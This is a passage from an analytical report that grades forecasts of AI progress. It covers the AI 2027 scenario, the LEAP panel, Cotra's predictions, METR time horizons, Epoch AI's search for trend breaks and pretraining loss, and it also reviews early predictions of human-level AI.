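Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But if the probabilities were right and the three events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time, so three outcomes are too few to show that the probabilities were wrong.

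A longer record shows a similar difference between forecasts about technology and forecasts about the geopolitics and investment around it. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% on full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Predictions from before 2025 scored 75% for industry and 63% for research, but only 38% for geopolitics and 38% for investment. The last two figures rest on four predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either figure by up to 25 points.

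Their yearly scores range from 44% to 75%, about the spread that chance alone would produce with six to ten predictions a year. The latest is 45%, and they have not visibly improved with practice. They also attach no probabilities to their predictions. A 48% hit rate would be poor for events they thought 90% likely and impressive for events they thought 20% likely. They point out that most of their predictions are of unusual events, which suggests that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, but nobody can work out the right one from the record.

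### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the scenario with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Its overall estimate is about 0.65.

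The 65% figure comes from averaging the 15 predictions within categories such as revenue or computing power, and then averaging across the categories. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the predictions concern computing power, and they think the real uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. Their reason is sensible, but using 65% instead of 84% delays the forecast by about seven months. The scenario's explosive phase begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, and the phase begins in about December 2027. At 84%, they become 25, and it begins in about May 2027. The authors also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after adjusting for that, they put the phase between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

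One of the 15 verdicts depends on a mistake in a graph. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the forecast. But because of an error, the graph published with the scenario showed a different path, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that one. The lower figure is the fairer grade for the public forecast because readers saw the graph, while the higher one is more useful for judging the model.

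The separate results also differ widely:

- **Software bugs.** The authors predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** They predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- **Valuation.** They had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October.
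- **Faster research.** They overestimated how much AI tools would speed up AI software research, mainly because they had overestimated how much the tools were already helping in early 2025.

The last error was in the estimate of the present value. Such errors are hard to avoid when nobody has measured the quantity well, and they carry over into every later year of the forecast.

The authors consider most of their qualitative predictions on schedule, such as agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. They admit that some predictions were easy, including a passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification, which was already true when they published it. They had imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead at two months at most.

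The grading covers only nine months of a scenario whose important claims concern 2027. Its authors doubt that even another full year of data will make anyone highly confident about whether the explosive phase will begin on time. The scenario gives few probabilities, so the grading tests its accuracy but not its calibration.

### Time horizons in 2026

The forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and less than 20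 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' number implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. METR estimated that 50% time horizons doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. If 80% time horizons grow at that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes nearly 6 hours by the end of December. The panel therefore seems to have extended the older, slower trend or expected recent growth to slow. It was even more cautious about later years. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028, although a doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in about September 2027.

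One strong model does not prove a trend, given the errors in each measurement, but Cotra had the same experience earlier in the year. On 14 January she forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised it to 24 in case progress had sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she then guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, though METR might not be able to measure it because the best models could already do nearly all of its tasks.

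Her new guess was two and a half times the upper end of her January range. She had allowed a one-in-five chance of a result above 40 hours, so an outcome as high as her new guess would not by itself show that she had been overconfident. She made this revision after keeping the same method for about seven weeks, which shows how fast an AI forecaster's opinion can change.

*AI 2027* may have erred in the opposite direction, by forecasting progress that is too fast. A central path from its authors' model reaches an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Getting there from the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or about one every month and a half. METR's fastest recent estimate, for models since 2024, was a doubling every 89 days. The May measurement was already close to the panel's forecast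 of about 3.4 hours, which makes that forecast look too low, but it was far short of the 120 hours in *AI 2027*.

### When fast progress settles questions first

Observers could see within weeks that LEAP's time-horizon forecast was too low, but if it had been too high, they could not have shown that before 31 December. The same was true of the FrontierMath forecasts made before o3, and the effect is larger for questions with distant deadlines. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance is the same every year. About 7 milestones arrive in the first year, so someone who then grades the settled questions finds that 7 out of 7 events happened when the forecasters had said 50%. After five years the count is about 29 out of 29. The record matches the forecast only at the end of the tenth year, when the remaining 50 or so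 questions all resolve "no".

A grader can avoid this by comparing the number of milestones reached so far with the number forecasters expected by now. In the example, they expected about 7 in the first year, and 7 arrived. To make this comparison, the grader needs a forecast for the date of grading, or at least an assumption about how the probability builds up over the years.

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems allows such a comparison because the panel gave probabilities for three dates. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts' median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both came in 2026, and the experts' probability for so early a date was below 10%. Grading only the 2040 answer would miss this and make the forecast look reasonably good, because the experts thought the event 60% likely by then.

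Even the 10% reflects the question's rules as well as what AI could do, because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* counts the answer as "no" unless the Clay Institute reports a solution. Many panellists who gave low probabilities cited the institute's two-year waiting period, which they thought made a "yes" for 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Mayland also accounted for the waiting period but still gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the detailed rules might explain why the other forecasts were so low.

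The institute is in no hurry. On 4 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It added that mathematicians still had an arduous journey to a rigorous human understanding, and defended the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process". None of LEAP's three questions has therefore formally resolved, and the experts' eventual score depends heavily on a committee's speed:

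| What decides the questions | 10% by 2027 | 20% by 2030 | 60% by 2040 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date of the proofs | yes | yes | yes | 0.54 |
| Clay accepts a proof in 2029 or 2030 | no | yes | yes | 0.27 |
| Clay takes about seven years, as it did for Poincaré | no | no | yes | 0.07 |

The mathematics is the same in all three rows. As with Mayland's answers, a good score would not mean that the panel had foreseen when AI could do this mathematics.

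The question also covers cases in which AI only assists. Five mathematicians must then judge whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. The Navier–Stokes proof could require such a judgment. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, but that they relied heavily on a strategy by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. AI's contribution would probably qualify, since the two mathematicians had been unable to take the last step.

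The panel had disagreed widely in 2025. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. The pessimists tended to dismiss company statements, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The press later identified Hassabis's problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company produced the proof 20 months after his statement. In this case, an interested party's claim was a better guide than a disinterested expert's caution, though it would be rash to generalize from it.

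The wording of some questions makes early resolution less of a problem. On Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) asked whether AI or humans would solve the next problem first. Around November 2025, its 230 participants gave AI a 38% chance. A human solution would have settled the question just as quickly as an AI solution did. A slight bias remains, because rapid AI progress brings the next solution forward. By contrast, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) can stay open until 2070. Its forecasters gave a 7% chance to a later date, which nobody can confirm for more than forty years.

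The State of AI Report sets a fixed deadline for each year's predictions, so early resolution does not distort its totals. Its record is biased in a different way, because most of its predictions are that something will happen within the year, and these can fail only if the event comes late or never. Its authors describe their misses as mostly errors of timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A reader could conclude from such a list that AI forecasters expect everything too soon, but the list leaves out events that came sooner than the authors imagined.

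### Cotra's ten predictions

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 show how an early grading can mislead even when it includes the open questions. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five others. She graded these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Task | Chance | Status on 13 August |
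|---|---|---|
| Play a Pokémon-style game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | not yet, but close |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel (a story game) | 80% | probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | done |
| Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a complex new card game | 20% | not yet |
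| Organise a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | not yet |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | not yet |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text game | 20% | not yet |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory journal | 20% | ambiguous |

The outcome of the prediction about a mathematics paper is ambiguous. AI agents had proved more than a dozen open results by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper unaided. She considers the prediction beaten in spirit, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs have since removed any doubt about the mathematical part.

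She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities suggest a smaller surprise. By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed. If each task had the same chance of being completed each day until it was done, a calibrated forecaster should have expected about 3.1 of the five likely tasks and 0.6 of the five unlikely ones by then, or 3.7 in total. The actual count is close to that, at three or four depending on whether the mathematics paper counts, or five if an AI agent has organised a birthday party that went unreported.

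Assuming an equal chance every day is probably too generous to her forecast. Models improve through the year, so more of the tasks should be completed in the later months, which would make three or four by August somewhat early. Progress in mathematics was also plainly ahead of her forecast. But the wedding task was nowhere near done, and she says her list may exaggerate the general pace because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

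The final count will also be weak evidence about her calibration. If she is well calibrated and the tasks are independent, AI will complete all five tasks she rated likely about a third of the time, and at least two of those she rated unlikely about a quarter of the time.

### Calibration and the direction of errors

The best evidence on calibration is in the last column of the AI Digest table. Respondents gave 906 ranges with a stated confidence of 80%, and 77% of those ranges contained the outcome. The share was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public opinion together. These forecasters' confidence was about right on benchmarks, but they were overconfident about the wider effects of AI.

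The 906 ranges provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because they concern only seven outcomes. One surprise in revenue made 47 ranges wrong at once. Treating each question as a single observation gives an average of 77% with a standard error of about 4 points, and even that assumes the seven questions are independent. Only a minority of forecasters gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld share may also be a little high, since Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the results. Even so, good calibration on the benchmarks is an improvement on 2022, when half of the results in Steinhardt's contest fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

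Cotra and LEAP give percentages, so readers can also check their calibration once enough of their questions resolve. Readers can't do this for *AI 2027* or the State of AI Report, however many of their predictions come due.

Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended on both the subject and the forecaster. Every forecast of 2025 revenue was too low, including the one in *AI 2027*, though most of its other predictions were too fast. Every forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The survey's respondents were too low on the other four benchmarks, though only barely on two, while Cotra was too high on most of the same tests. A forecaster who had concluded from the 2022 results that AI always beats expectations, and had raised every forecast for 2025, would have improved those for Cybench and revenue but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

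In 2026, the forecasts for time horizons and for mathematics were both too low, and the same advances in reasoning models may well explain both errors. If so, they amount to little more than one error, and the number of surprised forecasters overstates the case for raising forecasts for 2027.

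## Breaks in AI trends and tests that stop measuring

The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 seem to have been too low because they extended an old pace of progress after the pace had changed. Anyone who forecasts AI from past results has to decide how much of the record still applies and whether the tests behind it can still measure the best models.

### Epoch AI's search for a break

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI ability:

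- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% task time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

A score of 60% on an easy benchmark may show less ability than 20% on a hard one, so the researchers needed a common scale for their indices. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. For the mathematics index, the chance that a model of ability θ answers question j correctly is

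P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers found the values that best fit all the answers and scaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

They then fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The pace never changes |
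| Two straight lines | Reasoning models and other models each improve at their own constant pace |
| A line with at most one bend | The pace may change once |
| Logarithmic steepening | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
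| Hyperbolic | Ability becomes infinite on a finite date |

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers tested each curve on data it had not seen. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and measured how far later results were from the predictions. They then repeated the test, adding one observation to the fitting period each time, until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off. To test the ranking, they checked whether another curve came first when they left out single observations or blocks of data.

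Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit these three best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen continuously fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

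A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, possibly because developers have not trained models for its unusual conditions. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best where a computer can check them. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected. The result is a reason to doubt that all AI abilities sped up together, but it doesn't rule that out.

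### What a six-month test leaves open

Six months is too short to tell apart trends that later diverge widely. Suppose an index is rising by 15 points a year. Over the next six months, it gains 7.5 points if that pace holds and 8.2 if the pace doubles every two years. Noise in the scores could easily hide that difference. After five years, however, the index has gained 75 points at the constant pace and about 200 at the accelerating one.

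The tests also cover few separate periods. The tests on time horizons begin in January 2024 and the study was published in April 2026, which leaves room for only four six-month periods that don't overlap. The ECI tests have room for three.

The winning description also relies on hindsight, because nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models in June 2024, before companies had released any. The study is good evidence that a break occurred, but it doesn't show how to predict the next one.

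The break may have been more than one event. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum page begun in 2024, points out that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. Because OpenAI led the field at the time, its trend became the trend of the best models overall. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, and each company's pace roughly doubled once.

METR studied the later acceleration from inside Anthropic. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). It also estimated that the pace of broader capability gains had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

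METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of this, but nostalgebraist suspects it happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If METR is right, progress may keep accelerating, because each model helps to build the next, whereas nostalgebraist's explanation implies a single step up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

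### METR's task time horizon and its revision

To measure a time horizon, METR first pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the logarithm of the 50% time horizon is α/β. A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

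METR's first time-horizon paper, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised the tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and correcting others, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The doubling time over the whole record stayed at 196 days, partly because METR didn't retest any model from before 2023.

The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the new tasks lowered the time horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of the first GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones.

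The revision also strengthened the evidence for a break. On the old tasks, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days. That range includes 196 days, so the pace might not have changed. The new interval, 107 to 161 days, excludes 196 days.

Errors in the human times have less effect on the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but being off by the same factor would not change their growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to faster workers, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

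### When models solve nearly every task

METR can reliably measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, only if the model fails many of the longer tasks. When the model solves most of them, its time horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the test, and a few results can change the estimate substantially.

| Model and task set | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval |
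|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 3.5 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new tasks | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 doublings |

The new tasks narrowed the interval considerably, but it widened again with the next model in the series, Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. At 131 days per doubling, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers 16 months of progress.

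Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its new set, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the new set "nearly saturated". In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is within the interval METR gave in January, so the new figures don't suggest another break in this measure. A working week is about 40 hours,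 which was near the top of Cotra's January range for the end of 2026 and well below the 100 hours she guessed in March. But METR changed the tasks in between, and companies have since released stronger models.

The longer tests revealed weaknesses that the old ones could not. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models struggled with tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

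Success on test tasks may also be a poor guide to success in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company data on real research tasks with time horizons extrapolated from the ECI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

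Part of the gap could arise because the conversion of ECI scores into hours is an estimate. But METR has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, since they require less background knowledge and have clear tests of success. If the internal horizon keeps growing more slowly, a correct forecast of METR's measure could still predict AI's effect on research poorly.

### The break in pretraining loss

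Benchmarks run out of hard questions, but a model can always get better at predicting text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perfect predictions would give a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

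In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which is more than it would fall in four years at the old rate.

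Extending the old trend line would have missed this jump, but the new trend may not last either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. An OpenAI executive had described the model released around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If the whole jump was delayed work, the average since 2022, about 0.05 a year or a third of the current rate, is a better guide to the underlying pace.

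Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, partly supports this view. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. The first part of the recent fall therefore only regained a level OpenAI had already reached. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape results from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

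Loss and benchmark scores broke from their trends at different times. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage.

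In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but the ECI and METR's own capability index stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that these measures diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output.

A forecaster would therefore date the start of a new regime to 2024 using benchmark scores, but to 2026 using the loss. Climate scientists can calculate roughly how much warming a change in forcing will cause. Nobody has a comparable rule for how much a fall in loss will improve a model's abilities, so forecasters can't use the latest break to work out how far to raise their forecasts of what AI will do.

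### Years and doublings

The AI record covers only a few years, but much has changed in that time. If trends break because conditions change, a trend that has continued through large changes has passed a harder test than one that has merely lasted a long time.

Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the site of the longest continuous measurements, averaged about 326 parts per million in 1970 and 425 in 2024, a rise of 0.38 doublings (log₂(425/326)). GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, according to Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, which is 21,600 times as long, or 14.4 doublings, with a confidence interval of 13 to 17. Measured in doublings, the AI record is nearly 40 times as long as the climate record.

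Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same forcing, for physical reasons, but there is no similar reason for each doubling of an AI time horizon to be an equal gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

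Of the 14.4 doublings, 5.9 were below two minutes and 3.9 were in this flat stretch. Only 4.6 involved tasks longer than half an hour, which are more like the work that long-range forecasts are about. But the scale did not create the progress. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated ability scores without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, these scores rose almost exactly as METR's time horizons did.

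The comparison also matches carbon dioxide, which causes warming, with a time horizon, which is the outcome AI forecasters want to predict. The old climate projections were tested on how much warming carbon dioxide would produce. Its AI counterpart would be something like the computing power and research that go into a model, and a fair comparison would measure how reliably a given increase in those inputs produces a given increase in ability.

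Counting in doublings lengthens the forecast as well as the record. At 131 days per doubling, the next ten years contain 28 doublings, about twice as many as the whole record from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6. In years, the same forecast is only 1.4 times as long as the record. The ratios differ because the pace has increased, so the record averages fewer doublings per year than the forecast.

Doublings are more useful for forecasting when AI will reach a fixed level. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) requires 5.6 doublings, well under half the number the record already covers. But the measure may change meaning along the way. Cotra argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that most year-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks. If AI agents could divide up the work well enough, a system that reliably handled 80-hour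 tasks might manage projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, but if it partly does, the later doublings could be much easier than the earlier ones.

In the variance model for regimes, extra data from one regime add little information about the next, whether the data are counted in doublings or years. A better test is whether the record from before a break would have usefully forecast what came after it. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the time horizon grew from 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes, doubling about every 7.3 months. Extending that rate to February 2026 gives 4.8 more doublings and a time horizon of about 1.6 hours. Cotra reports a measured value of about 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings after GPT-4.

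The extrapolation is too low by a factor of more than seven. But its skill against a forecast of no change, measured in doublings, is 0.62, not far below the average of 0.69 for the 17 climate projections. Someone who trusted the old trend would have correctly expected AI to improve greatly by 2026 but badly underestimated how much. This is one test across one break, and nobody made the forecast at the time, because METR introduced the measure only in 2025.

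## Forecasts made ten or more years ahead about AI, politics and the economy

No forecast of METR's time horizon is ten years old yet, but people have published other long-range forecasts about AI for more than half a century, and researchers have scored long-range forecasts about politics and the economy. The early AI forecasts were mostly wrong or too vague to grade. Forecasts by nuclear weapons specialists and forecasts from simple economic models did much better, up to about 25 years ahead, but both results are based on few independent events.

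### Old dates for human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

The field as a whole was more cautious. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. About a quarter chose twenty years, and most chose fifty years or more than fifty. Computers had not reached that level by 1992, so the twenty-year answers were wrong. The fifty-year answers pointed to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and whether they were right depends on what counts as adult intelligence. The answer "more than fifty years" set no end date, so only the arrival of human-level AI by 2022 could have proved it wrong.

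In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If the forecasters had relied on good evidence, predictions from 1960 and 2010 should have given roughly the same year, so the later ones should have predicted a shorter wait. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of laypeople. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

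In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar pattern called Platt's law: whenever people are asked, they expect transformative AI in about thirty years. That is within the listeners' lifetimes, but the forecaster will probably have retired by the time the forecast can be checked.

These early predictions also lack probabilities. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports probabilities that four groups of experts gave in surveys in 2012 and 2013. The typical expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date in the 2040s, so nobody can score that forecast yet.

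### Milestones from the 2016 survey

A 2016 survey is a better test because it asked for probabilities on specific tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. Each of 32 tasks went to a random group of at least 24 respondents, who estimated when it would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to.

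Some respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. The two wordings are equivalent but produced different answers. The table's first column of dates gives the median answers to the first wording, from an analysis by Levermore (2023). The second gives Grace and colleagues' own estimates, which combine both wordings. Alexander judged when AI first did each of the tasks down to poker, and which of the next three it had not done by early 2023. The last three rows rely on later events.

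| Task | Even chance by, first wording | Even chance by, both wordings | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film a scene from a new angle, given one video | 2026 | 2028 | 2021 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
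| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2019 | not by early 2023 |
| Beat the best players at *StarCraft II* | 2021 | 2022 | not by early 2023 |
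| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 2022 | not by early 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2028 | 2026 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2050 | by 2026 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2059 | partly, by 2026 |

Of the ten tasks that the table shows AI achieving by 2023, six came earlier than forecast under the first wording, two came on time and two came a year late. Under the combined dates, nine came early and one came on time. Alexander was amazed that the experts had got the history essay exactly right, but they did so under only one of the two wordings, and the combined estimate for that task was about three years too late.

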